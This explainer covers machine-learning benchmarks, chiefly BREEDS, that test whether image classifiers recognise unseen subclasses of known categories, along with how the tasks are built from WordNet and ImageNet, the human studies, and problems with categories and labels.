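# Benchmarks that test classifiers on unseen subclasses of known categories

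## What does it mean to test a classifier on subclasses it has not seen?

Benchmarks for unseen subclasses test whether an image classifier that learned a broad category from some of its subclasses also recognises the others. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) gives the example of a model that learns the label "dog" from pictures of poodles and terriers and is then shown a Dalmatian, which it should also label "dog". Whether it does depends on which features it learned to rely on in training. If it relied on curly or wiry coats, it may well label the smooth, spotted Dalmatian as something else.

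Few training sets contain every kind of thing their labels cover, so classifiers often encounter unseen subclasses in practice. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a species classifier for biodiversity monitoring, which repeatedly encounters newly catalogued species from a known genus or family. The user may need to know only the family, which is not new.

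An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The network's earlier layers turn the pixels into numbers that describe the picture, called features, and the final layer turns the features into a score for each label. Training adjusts the network's weights until the right labels score highest on a large set of pictures that people have labelled.

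Much of the work on unseen subclasses uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers usually use the name to mean ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, many of them narrow, including more than a hundred kinds of dog. A bigger version, ImageNet-22K, contains those classes and about twenty times as many others. The classes come from WordNet, a database of English that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, with "Dalmatian" below "dog" and "dog" below "mammal". Researchers can therefore test a classifier on unseen kinds by using the hierarchy to group the existing narrow labels. Santurkar and colleagues did this for the four BREEDS tasks, the best-known benchmarks of this type, after editing the hierarchy by hand. The broad category that the classifier must name is the superclass, and the narrower classes inside it are subclasses, though many papers call them subpopulations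 or subtypes.

### The formal setup and the four measures

Su and colleagues define the setting exactly. Let *K* be the set of all subclasses and *J* the set of superclasses. A function *g* sends each subclass to its one superclass, so that *g*(Dalmatian) = dog. The researcher divides *K* into a seen set *S* and an unseen set *U* that have no member in common, under the condition that

*g*(*S*) = *g*(*U*) = *J*.

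Every superclass needs at least two subclasses, with at least one seen (in *S*) and at least one unseen (in *U*). Without a dog subclass in *S*, the model would have no training pictures labeled "dog" and could hardly learn the label, and without one in *U*, the test would not measure how well the model recognizes dogs.

In the basic version, the model trains on pictures from *S* labeled only by superclass, so a picture of a poodle is labeled "dog". At test time, the researcher checks whether the model's output for a picture of subclass *k* equals *g*(*k*). Su and colleagues use no pictures from *U* before this test, even to choose between finished models. That last restriction is easy to overlook. If a researcher runs the training ten times and keeps the run that does best on Dalmatians, Dalmatians have helped select the model and no longer count as unseen.

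The source data contain seen subclasses, and the target data contain unseen ones. Source accuracy is the share of new pictures of seen subclasses that the classifier assigns to the correct superclass. Target accuracy is the same share for pictures of unseen subclasses. The accuracy gap is source accuracy minus target accuracy, in percentage points, and relative accuracy is target accuracy divided by source accuracy.

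Suppose a researcher trains a model to tell dogs from cats, leaving one breed of each out of the training data, and then tests it on 100 new pictures of every breed, including the two left out. The numbers are invented.

| Subclass | Superclass | Set | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | dog | seen | 92 |
| Terrier | dog | seen | 94 |
| Tabby | cat | seen | 88 |
| Persian | cat | seen | 86 |
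| Dalmatian | dog | unseen | 51 |
| Siamese | cat | unseen | 75 |

Source accuracy is 360 out of 400, or 90%. Target accuracy is 126 out of 200, or 63%. The accuracy gap is 27 points and relative accuracy is 63/90, or 70%. (The average conceals that the model does no better than guessing on Dalmatians.)

The gap and relative accuracy can lead to different conclusions. A weaker model with 80% source accuracy and 56% target accuracy has a smaller gap, 24 points, but keeps the same 70% of its accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues use relative accuracy to compare training methods because a method may also change source accuracy. But a program that guesses randomly between "dog" and "cat" scores about 50% on both sets, so its gap is about zero and its relative accuracy is about 100%. Readers therefore also need to know the target accuracy and the number of superclasses. A target accuracy of 63% is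 poor with two labels but much better with seventeen, where guessing gives about 6%.

Source and target accuracy are measured on different subclasses, so a gap between them may partly reflect how hard each subclass is to recognise. Siamese cats, for example, might be harder to recognise than tabbies, whatever the model trained on. Santurkar and colleagues assign subclasses to source and target at random, which should even out such differences over many superclasses but can't guarantee an even match within any one of them.

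### Four problems that resemble it

Researchers often call the Dalmatian problem "subpopulation shift", but they disagree about what that phrase covers. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) use it when every group in the test data also occurred in training and only the proportions differ. When the test groups are entirely new, they call it domain generalization. By that definition the BREEDS tasks are not subpopulation shift, although Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase in their title. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use the phrase more broadly. They distinguish "attribute imbalance", where some subgroups are rare in training, from "attribute generalization", where some do not occur in training at all, and they put the BREEDS task Living-17 in the second category.

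When a subclass is rare in the training data, a training method can give its examples more weight. For instance, if one training dog in fifty is a Dalmatian, the method can count each Dalmatian picture ten times. This is impossible when the subclass is absent, so the model has to recognize Dalmatians from whatever they share with the poodles and terriers it was trained on. The goals also tend to differ. For groups that appear in training, Koh and colleagues typically try to lower the error on the worst-performing group, while for new groups they look at the average error. Target accuracy on the BREEDS tasks is also an average.

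Zero-shot learning is a different task, in which a model has to name classes for which it had no labelled pictures, usually with the help of a description of each class in words or attributes. Given a picture of a Dalmatian, a zero-shot system would have to output "Dalmatian", while a classifier tested on unseen subclasses would have to output "dog", a label with many training pictures. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, warn that some published zero-shot results are flawed because the models had pretrained on the test classes. The same mistake is possible in tests on unseen subclasses.

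Out-of-distribution detection concerns inputs that belong to none of the known classes. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) imagine testing a classifier that separates apes from bears. Pictures of a meerkat and a house number have no correct label, so the classifier should decline to label them. Two other pictures show apes of breeds missing from the training data, whose correct label is "ape". A classifier that refused every unfamiliar ape would avoid mistakes but be useless for recognizing new breeds. Jaeger and colleagues also point out that whether such an ape counts as an outlier is largely a matter of opinion. Testing whether the classifier labels it "ape" is therefore better defined than testing whether it flags an outlier, because the correct label is not in dispute.

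The last related problem is transfer between visual styles, such as training on cartoons and testing on photographs. The kinds of object can stay the same while their depiction changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, report some evidence that handling new styles and handling new subclasses do not depend on a single ability. They collected 10,000 icons in 50 classes from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. In one experiment they held out every icon in Microsoft's style, and in another they held out 50 subclasses, such as the ducks in the class "bird". A ResNet, a standard type of image network, did best of three networks on the new style (58.3%) and worst on the new subclasses (57.5%). This ranking is weak evidence, because only 2.5 points separated the three networks on subclasses. Stronger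 evidence comes from a network that processes the image at several scales. It reached 65.1% on the unseen style, compared with 48.5% for a similar network called DenseNet, but their accuracies on unseen subclasses differed by less than one point.

### Earlier versions of the test

Su and colleagues trace the setting to an appendix of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). That is the earliest use in the image classification literature they cite, but researchers in text classification had used the same design twelve years earlier.

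The 20 Newsgroups collection consists of about 20,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups. The group names form a small hierarchy, with groups such as rec.autos and rec.sport.hockey under "rec", for recreation. Dai, Xue and colleagues (2007) made six tasks from the collection in *Co-clustering based Classification for Out-of-domain Documents*. In each task, a classifier must distinguish two top-level topics, and the training and test data cover different subtopics. For "rec" against "talk", the training posts are about cars, motorcycles, guns and miscellaneous politics, and the test posts are about baseball, hockey, the Middle East and religion. These tasks fully meet the formal definition because both top-level topics appear in the training and test data, but no subtopic appears in both.

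On the "rec" against "talk" task, Dai and colleagues found that a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, mislabelled 23.3% of the test posts. When they trained and tested the same method on separate portions of the test subtopics, the error was 0.3%. Across the six tasks, the error was 10.3% to 31.7% on unseen subtopics and 0.3% to 1.2% after training on the test subtopics. The low errors show that a classifier trained on posts about hockey and religion can easily tell them apart, so the high errors come from the change of subtopic and not from hard test material. The accuracy gap leaves this open. It also can't be calculated from these pairs of errors, because the second figure in each pair does not measure source accuracy.

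Dai and colleagues' method cut the error on this task to 3.5%, but it also used the unlabelled test posts during training, which the stricter rules of Su and colleagues forbid. *Boosting for Transfer Learning* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2007) split the newsgroups in the same way and added a small number of labelled posts from the target subtopics to the training data. It also applied the idea to a table of edible and poisonous mushrooms, in which the older training data covered only mushrooms with enlarging stalks and the test data only those with tapering ones.

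The 2018 preprint by Hendrycks and Dietterich includes an image test on CIFAR-100, a set of very small pictures in 20 superclasses of five subclasses each. They held out one, two, three or four subclasses from every superclass, trained a network on the rest, and averaged the results. The error was 13.2% on subclasses the network had trained on and 59.7% on the others, a gap of 46.5 points. The average includes runs with only one seen subclass per superclass, which is about as hard as the test can be made. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), published about a month before BREEDS, uses the same superclasses to study what a network loses as it learns new material. The network first learns "aquatic mammals" from dolphins and then trains on whales under the same label, so the experiment doesn't test how it handles subclasses it has never seen.

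Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) moved the test to ImageNet and called it "subtype robustness". They chose 25 broad types by hand, including bird, bear, footwear and vegetable. A subclass counted as seen if it was in ImageNet-1K, and as unseen if it was only in ImageNet-22K. They took networks already trained on ImageNet-1K, retrained only the last layer on the seen subclasses to predict the 25 types, and measured accuracy on both groups. Every network was noticeably less accurate on the unseen subclasses. The architectures' results also lay close to a common trend line when plotted against ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so no architecture stood out as unusually good at the task.

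Su and colleagues rebuilt this test in 2026 with 383 seen and 3,872 unseen subclasses. When they kept the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 fixed, as in Hendrycks and Dietterich's two-stage method, the accuracy gap was 28.0 points. When they trained the same architecture from random initial weights on the seen subclasses alone, accuracy fell from 91.0% on seen subclasses to 60.7% on unseen ones, a gap of 30.3 points and a relative accuracy of 67%. The gap therefore does not come from the two-stage method. A drawback of Hendrycks and Dietterich's categories is that ImageNet-1K has 117 seen subclasses for "dog" but only one each for "fungus" and "beverage", so the difficulty of the test varies greatly across the 25 labels. The BREEDS tasks avoid this by giving every superclass in a task the same number of subclasses.

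## How are the benchmarks built from WordNet and ImageNet?

Giving every superclass the same number of subclasses requires a list of superclasses. A useful list has categories that are about equally broad and that people can recognise in photographs. WordNet does not supply such a list, so Santurkar and colleagues edited its hierarchy by hand, then wrote a short procedure that turns a level of the edited hierarchy into a test.

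The hierarchy has a node for each word meaning and links from broader meanings (parents) to narrower ones (children). The top node, "entity", is the root, and a node's level is the number of links between it and the root. Nodes without children are leaves. In the BREEDS tasks, the leaves are classes from ImageNet-1K, which began as the dataset for a yearly image recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers chose the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another. This matters for a test on unseen subclasses because, if "dog" and "poodle" were both classes, a random split could put "dog" in the training data and "poodle" in the test data, and the "dog" photographs would probably include poodles.

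### Why WordNet's own categories do not work

WordNet's upper levels hardly separate the ImageNet classes. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) found that of the 1,000 classes below "entity", 997 are also below "physical entity", 958 below "object" and 949 below "whole". They wanted to divide ImageNet into man-made and natural halves. The node "artifact" covers 522 classes and "living thing" covers 410, so they had to assign the remaining 68 by hand.

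WordNet's lower levels have more structure, but much of it has little to do with how things look. Santurkar and colleagues point out that many WordNet nodes group objects by function. "Covering", for instance, includes umbrellas, roofs, pajamas, football helmets and book jackets. A classifier that learned "covering" from umbrellas and pajamas would have almost no visible basis for applying the label to a roof, so researchers would learn little about the classifier if it failed.

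WordNet also divides some parts of the world much more finely than others. The subtree below "dog" is 25 times as large as the one below "cat". This is partly due to ImageNet, whose 2012 contest organisers replaced 90 other classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120 according to Russakovsky and colleagues. A node's level is therefore a poor guide to how specific it is, and taking all nodes at one level gives a mixture of very broad and very narrow categories.

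A WordNet node can also have several parents, so superclasses can overlap. "Covering" and "commodity" share 49 ImageNet classes, including the bow tie, the diaper and the knee pad. If both were superclasses in the same task, a picture of a bow tie would have two correct labels, and the scoring would count one of them as an error.

### Grouping the classes automatically

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, had already grouped ImageNet classes with WordNet and without manual editing. They did this to find out whether a network still learns generally useful features when its training labels are coarse, rather than to test it on unseen subclasses. This required many label sets of different coarseness for the same pictures.

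The bottom-up method merges all leaves that share a parent, treats each merged group as a new leaf, and repeats. It can produce 18 label sets. The five that were used have 918, 753, 486, 79 and 9 classes. The top-down method cuts the hierarchy at a fixed distance from the root. It can produce only three label sets, with 127, 10 and 2 classes.

WordNet's unevenness affects both methods. Of the 127 categories from the top-down method, 65 are still single ImageNet classes. This did not harm Huh and colleagues' experiments, but BREEDS could not use those 65 because it needs at least two subclasses per category. At its coarser settings, the bottom-up method instead makes some categories too broad. In a 36-category version that Santurkar and colleagues examined, "organism" contains all the animals, from the stingray to the golden retriever, while "produce" contains only fruits and vegetables such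 as figs and zucchini. Holding out some organisms is a far bigger change than holding out some produce, so an average over the two would be hard to interpret.

Huh and colleagues also suggested that class labels might work better if they followed visual similarity as well as WordNet's meanings. They took a network trained on the narrow ImageNet classes and, for each broad category, compared how often its answer fell in the right broad category with how often, on average, it named the right narrow class. The broad accuracy was clearly higher for mammals, fruit and birds. When the network got a bird wrong, for example, it tended to choose another bird. This effect was absent for tools and home appliances, whose members look unlike one another.

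Another way around the problem is to pick a few good nodes by hand. The software library robustness, which now also contains the BREEDS code, has an older tool that takes this approach with unedited WordNet. Its guide, *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, lists ready-made sets such as "mixed_10" (dog, bird, insect, monkey, car, cat, truck, fruit, fungus and boat). The tool does not divide the subclasses of these categories into seen and unseen. It also lets the user request a number of superclasses under a chosen node. In the BREEDS software, the user specifies a level instead, which makes sense only if nodes at the same level are about equally specific.

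### The manual edits

Santurkar and colleagues edited WordNet to group things by visual characteristics instead of abstract relationships such as function. They also edited it to put nodes of similar specificity at the same distance from the root, however finely WordNet divides them. For example, they placed "dog" at the same level as "cat" and "flower", although the dog subtree is much larger.

Editing the WordNet hierarchy required only four kinds of operation. One is collapsing a node, which removes it and links each of its parents directly to each of its children. This is useful for levels that add no distinction between classes. In the counts by Yosinski and colleagues, "living thing" and "organism" both cover 410 ImageNet classes, so an editor could collapse "organism" without changing any grouping. Everything below it would move one level closer to the root.

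Inserting a dummy parent above a node has the reverse effect, pushing the node and everything below it down one level. For example, if "flower" were at level 4 and "dog" at level 5 (invented numbers), one dummy parent above "flower" would move it to level 5 as well, without changing any class's category.

Deleting a node removes it together with all its links. Santurkar and colleagues deleted abstract nodes that convey nothing about appearance, such as "covering". Unlike a collapse, a deletion leaves the node's children without that parent, so the editor may have to add an edge linking a child to a new parent. In the published Entity-13 task, some former coverings now sit under other categories, with umbrellas under "accessory", pajamas under "garment" and tile roofs under "man-made structure".

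The benchmarks leave out some ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere in the hierarchy. Every node in the hierarchy has a single parent, so no class can belong to two superclasses at the same level. Nodes at the same level are also about equally broad. In Living-17, for example, "dog" is one of seventeen categories, alongside "domestic cat", "bear" and "grouse".

Deciding whether "dog" is as specific as "grouse", or whether two objects look enough alike to share a parent, required judgement, and the result does not always follow the principles. For example, Entity-30 still has the superclasses "tool" and "home appliance", the two categories that Huh and colleagues had used as examples of categories whose members look unlike one another.

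### From the hierarchy to a task

Once the hierarchy is edited, the remaining steps follow a fixed procedure, which Santurkar and colleagues give in pseudocode. The class "bear" in Living-17 illustrates the procedure.

1. Choose a root, a level *L* and an even number *N* of subclasses per superclass. The root limits the task to one part of the hierarchy. For Living-17 it is "living thing", with *L* = 5 and *N* = 4.
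2. Take every node at level *L* that lies below the root. Each one is a candidate superclass, and "bear" is among them.
3. Drop every candidate with fewer than *N* ImageNet classes below it. ImageNet-1K has exactly four bears: the American black bear, the brown bear, the sloth bear and the ice bear, which is WordNet's name for the polar bear. "Bear" therefore stays in, with none to spare.
4. Draw *N* classes at random from each remaining superclass. For "bear" this means taking all four. For "dog" it means taking four breeds out of more than a hundred.
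5. Put half of the drawn classes in the source and half in the target, again at random. In the published task, the sloth bear and the American black bear are in the source, and the ice bear and the brown bear are in the target.
6. Pool the images of all source classes and, separately, those of all target classes, and replace each narrow label with the name of the superclass.

The model then trains on photographs of sloth bears and American black bears, all labelled "bear", along with photographs of the other sixteen superclasses. At test time it has to apply the label to polar bears and brown bears. Sloth bears and most American black bears have black fur, so the model could do well in training by relying partly on dark fur, which would not help it recognize a polar bear.

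A larger *N* gives the model more varied training examples of each category but eliminates more categories at step 3. With *N* = 6, for example, Living-17 would lose "bear".

Santurkar and colleagues made four tasks with this procedure. The test images are ImageNet-1K's 50 validation images per class, so a task with *M* superclasses has 50 × *M* × *N*/2 test images on each side. The last column gives the accuracy of random guessing.

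| Task | Root | Level | Superclasses | Subclasses per superclass | ImageNet classes | Test images per side | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | entity | 3 | 13 | 20 | 260 | 6,500 | 7.7% |
| Entity-30 | entity | 4 | 30 | 8 | 240 | 6,000 | 3.3% |
| Living-17 | living thing | 5 | 17 | 4 | 68 | 1,700 | 5.9% |
| Non-living-26 | non-living thing | 5 | 26 | 4 | 104 | 2,600 | 3.8% |

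The number in each name is the number of superclasses. Half of the subclasses are in the source, so a model trains on ten subclasses of each superclass in Entity-13, four in Entity-30 and two in the other tasks. Russakovsky and colleagues report between 732 and 1,300 training images per class, with an average of about 1,280. The source therefore has roughly 43,500 training images in Living-17 and about 166,500 in Entity-13, compared with about 1.28 million in the full ImageNet-1K.

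Lower levels of the hierarchy have narrower categories. Entity-13 has a single "bird" superclass, Entity-30 has "passerine" (perching birds) and "aquatic bird", and Living-17 has "grouse" and "parrot". In Entity-13, a model might have to recognise an albatross as a bird after training on ten other kinds, including king penguins and quails. In Living-17, it has to recognise a black grouse as a grouse after training on only two other kinds, ptarmigans and prairie chickens. The unseen bird differs more from the seen ones in Entity-13, but the model has more kinds to learn from. Santurkar and colleagues expect broad superclasses with many subclasses to make a harder benchmark. The four tasks can't test this cleanly because they differ in category breadth, number of seen subclasses, number of labels and amount of training data all at once.

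The same ImageNet class can also be seen in one task and unseen in another. For example, the garter snake is a target class in Entity-13 but a source class in Entity-30 and Living-17. The source data of Entity-30 therefore includes some of the subclasses that are meant to be unseen in Entity-13, so a fair test requires a separate model for each task.

The number of test images limits how precisely a benchmark can measure accuracy. For a ResNet-18, a small version of the standard ResNet, Santurkar and colleagues report target accuracy with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.2 points on Entity-13 and ±2.3 points on Living-17. A difference of one or two points between methods on Living-17 may therefore be noise. Intervals of this width are what one would expect from random variation in the choice of test photographs, and they don't account for variation in the choice of subclasses. Each superclass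 in Living-17 has only two unseen subclasses (for "bear", two species with 100 photographs in total), so a different pair could easily change the result for that superclass by more than the interval suggests.

### Random, "good" and "bad" splits

A single random draw can split the subclasses unevenly. In Entity-13's mammal category, for example, the ten source subclasses include three dog breeds, two kinds of domestic cat and a tiger, while the target has six dog breeds and no cats. More than half of the test on unseen mammals therefore uses dogs, and the model has already trained on three other dog breeds.

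The edits to the hierarchy do not prevent this. They put "dog" at a suitable level, but when the superclass is broader than "dog", step 4 still draws from ImageNet's full list of classes, where a large share of the mammals are dogs. The effect is stronger in Entity-30, where seven of the eight subclasses of "carnivore" are dog breeds. The eighth, the black-footed ferret, is in the source, so all four unseen carnivores are dogs. A model could classify every unseen carnivore correctly without being able to recognise a lion or a bear as a carnivore.

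Santurkar and colleagues also define two less random kinds of split. In a "good", or less adversarial, split, seen and unseen subclasses share a common parent below the superclass, so each unseen subclass has close relatives in the training data. In a "bad", or more adversarial, split, the seen and unseen subclasses are farther apart in the hierarchy. For "mammal", a good split might put some dogs, some cats and some monkeys on each side, while a bad split might put all the dogs on one side and all the monkeys on the other. A researcher can therefore vary how far the unseen subclasses are from the seen ones while keeping the superclasses, the number of subclasses and most other things the same.

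Distance means distance in the edited hierarchy, which only approximates difference in appearance. Two animals with the same parent may look less alike than two from distant branches. The options also can change this distance very little when a superclass has only a few subclasses and no intermediate groups between them, as is probably the case for the four bears.

### The software

The code is part of the Python library robustness. As its guide *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks* explains, users supply their own copy of ImageNet, and the library can download three small text files that describe the edited hierarchy. The first lists the ImageNet classes with their numbers, identifiers and names. The second lists the hierarchy's links, one parent and child per line, and the third gives the name of every node. A researcher who disagrees with an edit can change a line in the second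 file and regenerate the tasks.

Most users need only the ready-made functions, one for each published task. The function for Living-17, for example, returns the superclasses, the subclasses on each side of the split and the label names, and another command loads the matching images. To design a new task, the user specifies a level, a minimum number of subclasses, an optional root and the type of split (random, good, bad or none). With no split, all the subclasses stay together, which gives an ordinary classification task over the same broad categories.

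If the user does not specify the number of subclasses per superclass for a new task, the program uses the number in the smallest superclass, so one small superclass can reduce the number of subclasses in all the others. The user can also turn off balancing, which includes more data but leaves superclasses with different numbers of subclasses, as in the older test by Hendrycks and Dietterich.

The guide's sample code creates source and target datasets, but then mistakenly builds the loader for the target images from the source dataset. Anyone who copies these lines unchanged will test the model on seen subclasses twice and find no accuracy gap. The guide also describes one example as a less adversarial split, but the code for it specifies a random one.

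### What the design controls and what it leaves to choice

The main advantage of drawing both the seen and unseen subclasses from ImageNet-1K is that all the images were collected in the same way. Russakovsky and colleagues describe how the organisers gathered candidate images by entering WordNet synonyms into several search engines. They often added the name of the parent category, so they searched for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and they translated the queries into other languages. Paid workers then checked whether each picture showed the right thing. If researchers collected new photographs for the unseen subclasses, accuracy could fall because the websites, cameras or checking rules were different. In BREEDS, these are largely the same for seen and unseen subclasses.

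Santurkar and colleagues also had a practical reason. The images Hendrycks and Dietterich used for their unseen subclasses were no longer publicly available in 2020. BREEDS needs no photographs or labels beyond those in ImageNet-1K.

Anyone can also look up exactly which subclasses are in the source and which are in the target, but how the pictures differ is less clear. Photographs of polar bears often show snow and ice, which are rare in photographs of sloth bears. When a model fails on polar bears, the cause may be the white fur, the white background or both, and the benchmark does not separate them. This is often acceptable in practice, because new kinds of animal tend to come with new surroundings. But a low target accuracy can reflect unfamiliar surroundings as well as unfamiliar animals.

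Wrong labels could also weaken the separation between seen and unseen subclasses. If brown bears are meant to be unseen but ImageNet labels one as an American black bear, it could enter the training data. Such errors are probably rare, since Russakovsky and colleagues found only five when they checked 1,500 test images by hand. But the mistakes that matter here are between similar species, which are hard for non-experts to spot, so their check may have missed some.

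The procedure can generate many tasks, but most published results use one fixed version of each benchmark. Even with the same four subclasses in every Living-17 superclass, there are six ways to choose which two are seen in training. Across seventeen superclasses, that makes 6<sup>17</sup>, or about 17 trillion, possible splits. A fixed version lets researchers compare methods on identical data, but they may gradually adapt their methods to the peculiarities of that split. They can check for this by swapping the seen and unseen subclasses, for example by training on polar bears and brown bears and testing on the other two bear subclasses. Random assignment should make the two sides about equally difficult, so a method with a real advantage should keep most of it after the swap.

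Every random split uses the same edited hierarchy, so drawing new splits does not remove the influence of the hand-made categories. Measuring how much the results depend on those edits would require building a second hierarchy independently and repeating the tests on it.

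## Can people do the task, and are the categories fair?

A low target accuracy is informative only if photographs show what belongs to each category. With a category such as WordNet's "covering", almost any learner would fail on the unseen subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues removed such categories by hand, then gave the four BREEDS tasks to people to check the result.

### The human study

The participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker saw two groups of 20 photographs, with each group showing seen subclasses of a different superclass, and then sorted 12 photographs of unseen subclasses into the two groups. For example, a worker might see sloth bears and American black bears in one group and macaws and lorikeets in the other, then have to place polar bears and cockatoos. Santurkar and colleagues left the groups unnamed so that people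 would go by what the pictures showed. In a control version, the 12 photographs were new pictures of the seen subclasses. All photographs had the same size and cropping as the models' inputs.

Each superclass was paired with three others chosen at random, and three people did each task for 15 cents apiece. For Living-17, this makes 51 pairings and 1,836 sorting decisions on unseen subclasses.

Santurkar and colleagues report that, on all four tasks, people did well on seen subclasses and only slightly worse on unseen ones. So, on average, the photographs of unseen subclasses show the same categories as the photographs of seen ones.

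Hiding the names removes only some of a person's prior knowledge. Someone who sees a group of poodles and terriers will recognise them as dogs, and probably already knows what a Dalmatian looks like. The "unseen" subclasses are new to the model but rarely to the person. The study therefore shows that people with a lifetime of seeing animals and objects can recognise the categories, but not that the source photographs alone contain enough information to learn them.

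The random pairings also made most of the tasks fairly easy. If each superclass in Living-17 was independently paired with three others, there was only about a one in three chance that anyone had to tell dogs from wolves. A typical pairing was more like bears and parrots, so the study provides little evidence about whether people can tell similar categories apart.

Santurkar and colleagues repeated the study with the categories that Huh and colleagues had made automatically from unedited WordNet. People did worse on those even when the photographs came from seen subclasses, so the difficulty must lie in the categories themselves. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. When they relabelled ImageNet's validation images, they used WordNet parents to divide the classes among their annotators, but many of the resulting groups made little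 sense and they had to revise them by hand.

However, the two sets of categories were not equally broad. Santurkar and colleagues compared Entity-13 with a 36-category version, and Living-17 with the living part of a 753-category version. Those 753 categories cover 1,000 classes, an average of 1.3 classes each. Narrow categories tend to be harder to tell apart, so some of Living-17's advantage may come from its broader categories rather than from the editing.

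### People against a network

Santurkar and colleagues compared people's scores with those of DenseNet-121, a standard image-classification network. The network was more accurate than people on subclasses it had seen in training but less accurate on unseen ones.

The people chose between two groups, while a BREEDS model has to choose among 13 to 30, which is harder. Santurkar and colleagues therefore rescored the model on pairs. For an image from one of two superclasses, they compared only the probabilities the model gave to those two and took the higher one as its answer. Suppose a model gives a polar bear 50% for "dog", 30% for "bear" and 1% for "crab" (invented numbers). It is wrong in the full task and in the pair "bear" and "dog", but right in the pair "bear" and "crab". The average over random pairs is the score to compare with the human one, and by that measure the network still did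 worse than people on unseen subclasses.

The comparison is still not quite equal. The network had about 2,500 training photographs for each Living-17 superclass, while the person had 20 photographs and a lifetime of experience. Some workers on 15-cent tasks were probably careless. Random clicking pulls human scores towards 50% on both seen and unseen subclasses, so it could explain why people scored below the network on the seen ones, but not why they scored above it on the unseen ones. It would also slightly reduce the measured human drop. If one answer in ten were random, a true drop of 5 points would be measured as 4.5.

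### Categories that a photograph does not show

The average human score can be high even if a few categories are bad, since each superclass in Entity-30 contributes only a thirtieth of the average. The published subclass lists contain several doubtful cases.

| Subclass | Superclass | Task | Set | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillot | footwear | Entity-30 | seen | Not visible: the pictures mostly show swimsuits |
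| Knee pad | footwear | Entity-30 | unseen | Not visible |
| Christmas stocking | footwear | Entity-30 | unseen | Partly visible, from its boot-like shape |
| Corn, acorn | fruit | Entity-30 | unseen | Not visible without botany |
| Padlock | tool | Entity-30 | seen | Not visible: grouped by function |
| Parking meter | timepiece | Non-living-26 | unseen | Barely visible: some have a dial or display |
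| Coyote | wolf | Living-17 | seen | Neither: wrong name, but a fair visual group |
| Laptop and notebook | digital computer | Non-living-26 | one seen, one unseen | Near-duplicates: too easy |

Entity-30 probably classes the maillot as footwear because ImageNet has two classes with that name. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that WordNet defines one as tights for dancers or gymnasts and the other as a one-piece bathing suit. Tights cover the feet, which would explain the placement. But after looking at the images, Volkov and colleagues list swimsuit and maillot as near-synonyms, so a model trained on Entity-30 learns to label swimwear as footwear. This could affect its answers for "swimming trunks", an unseen subclass of "garment", whose seen subclasses are academic gowns, aprons, miniskirts and fur coats. If a model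 labels swimming trunks "footwear", the training labels may be the cause.

"Fruit" is worse, because none of its unseen subclasses is a typical fruit. The model trains on strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and the test images come from the classes "buckeye", "acorn", "corn" and "ear". The "ear" class should contain spikes of grain, but Volkov and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of its images show corn, so about half of the test on unseen fruit is corn. Corn kernels and acorns are fruits in botany, but so are cucumbers and zucchini, which Entity-30 puts under "vegetable". Nobody could tell from the photographs that Entity-30 uses the botanical definition for corn but the culinary one for cucumbers.

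In Entity-13, the same two classes cause the opposite problem. "Corn" is a seen subclass of "produce" and "ear" is an unseen one, so the model is tested on something very close to what it trained on.

Even in the edited WordNet, the category "tool" still groups things by use. Its seen subclasses are quills, screws, padlocks and combination locks, and its unseen ones are fountain pens, screwdrivers, shovels and torches. Training on quills may help a little with fountain pens, but it is hard to see how training on padlocks helps with shovels. Putting coyotes in the category "wolf" is a much milder problem, because a coyote looks like a wolf despite being a different species, and a network trained only on images and category numbers doesn't use the word "wolf".

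ImageNet's "laptop" and "notebook" classes contain pictures of the same kind of object. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists them among the dataset's essentially duplicate pairs. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet's training photographs. It labelled 44.6% of the "laptop" pictures as notebooks and only 35.8% as laptops. Notebooks make up half of the unseen digital computers in Non-living-26, so half of that part of the test does not really use an unseen subclass.

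Unfair categories may well explain part of the gap on the tasks with man-made objects, but most of it needs another explanation. If they alone made a model fail on every unseen image of footwear, fruit, tools and swimming trunks in Entity-30, the model would lose 650 of the 6,000 target images, or about 11 points of target accuracy. The gap for a ResNet-18 on this task is about 38 points. The gap is still about 34 points on Living-17, which has no categories based on function.

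### Wrong labels in ImageNet

The BREEDS tasks use ImageNet's labels unchanged, and those labels are much less reliable than the contest organisers' own check of 1,500 images suggested. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 wildlife experts examine all 13,450 validation images of wild animals, and the experts judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. When the experts' votes were tied, the label was counted as correct. Volkov and colleagues also put the error rate at about 12% for the whole validation set, and report that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one ImageNet class and 3.8% show none. According to Kisel and colleagues, one reason for the errors is that the workers who checked each image saw only one proposed label, without similar classes as alternatives.

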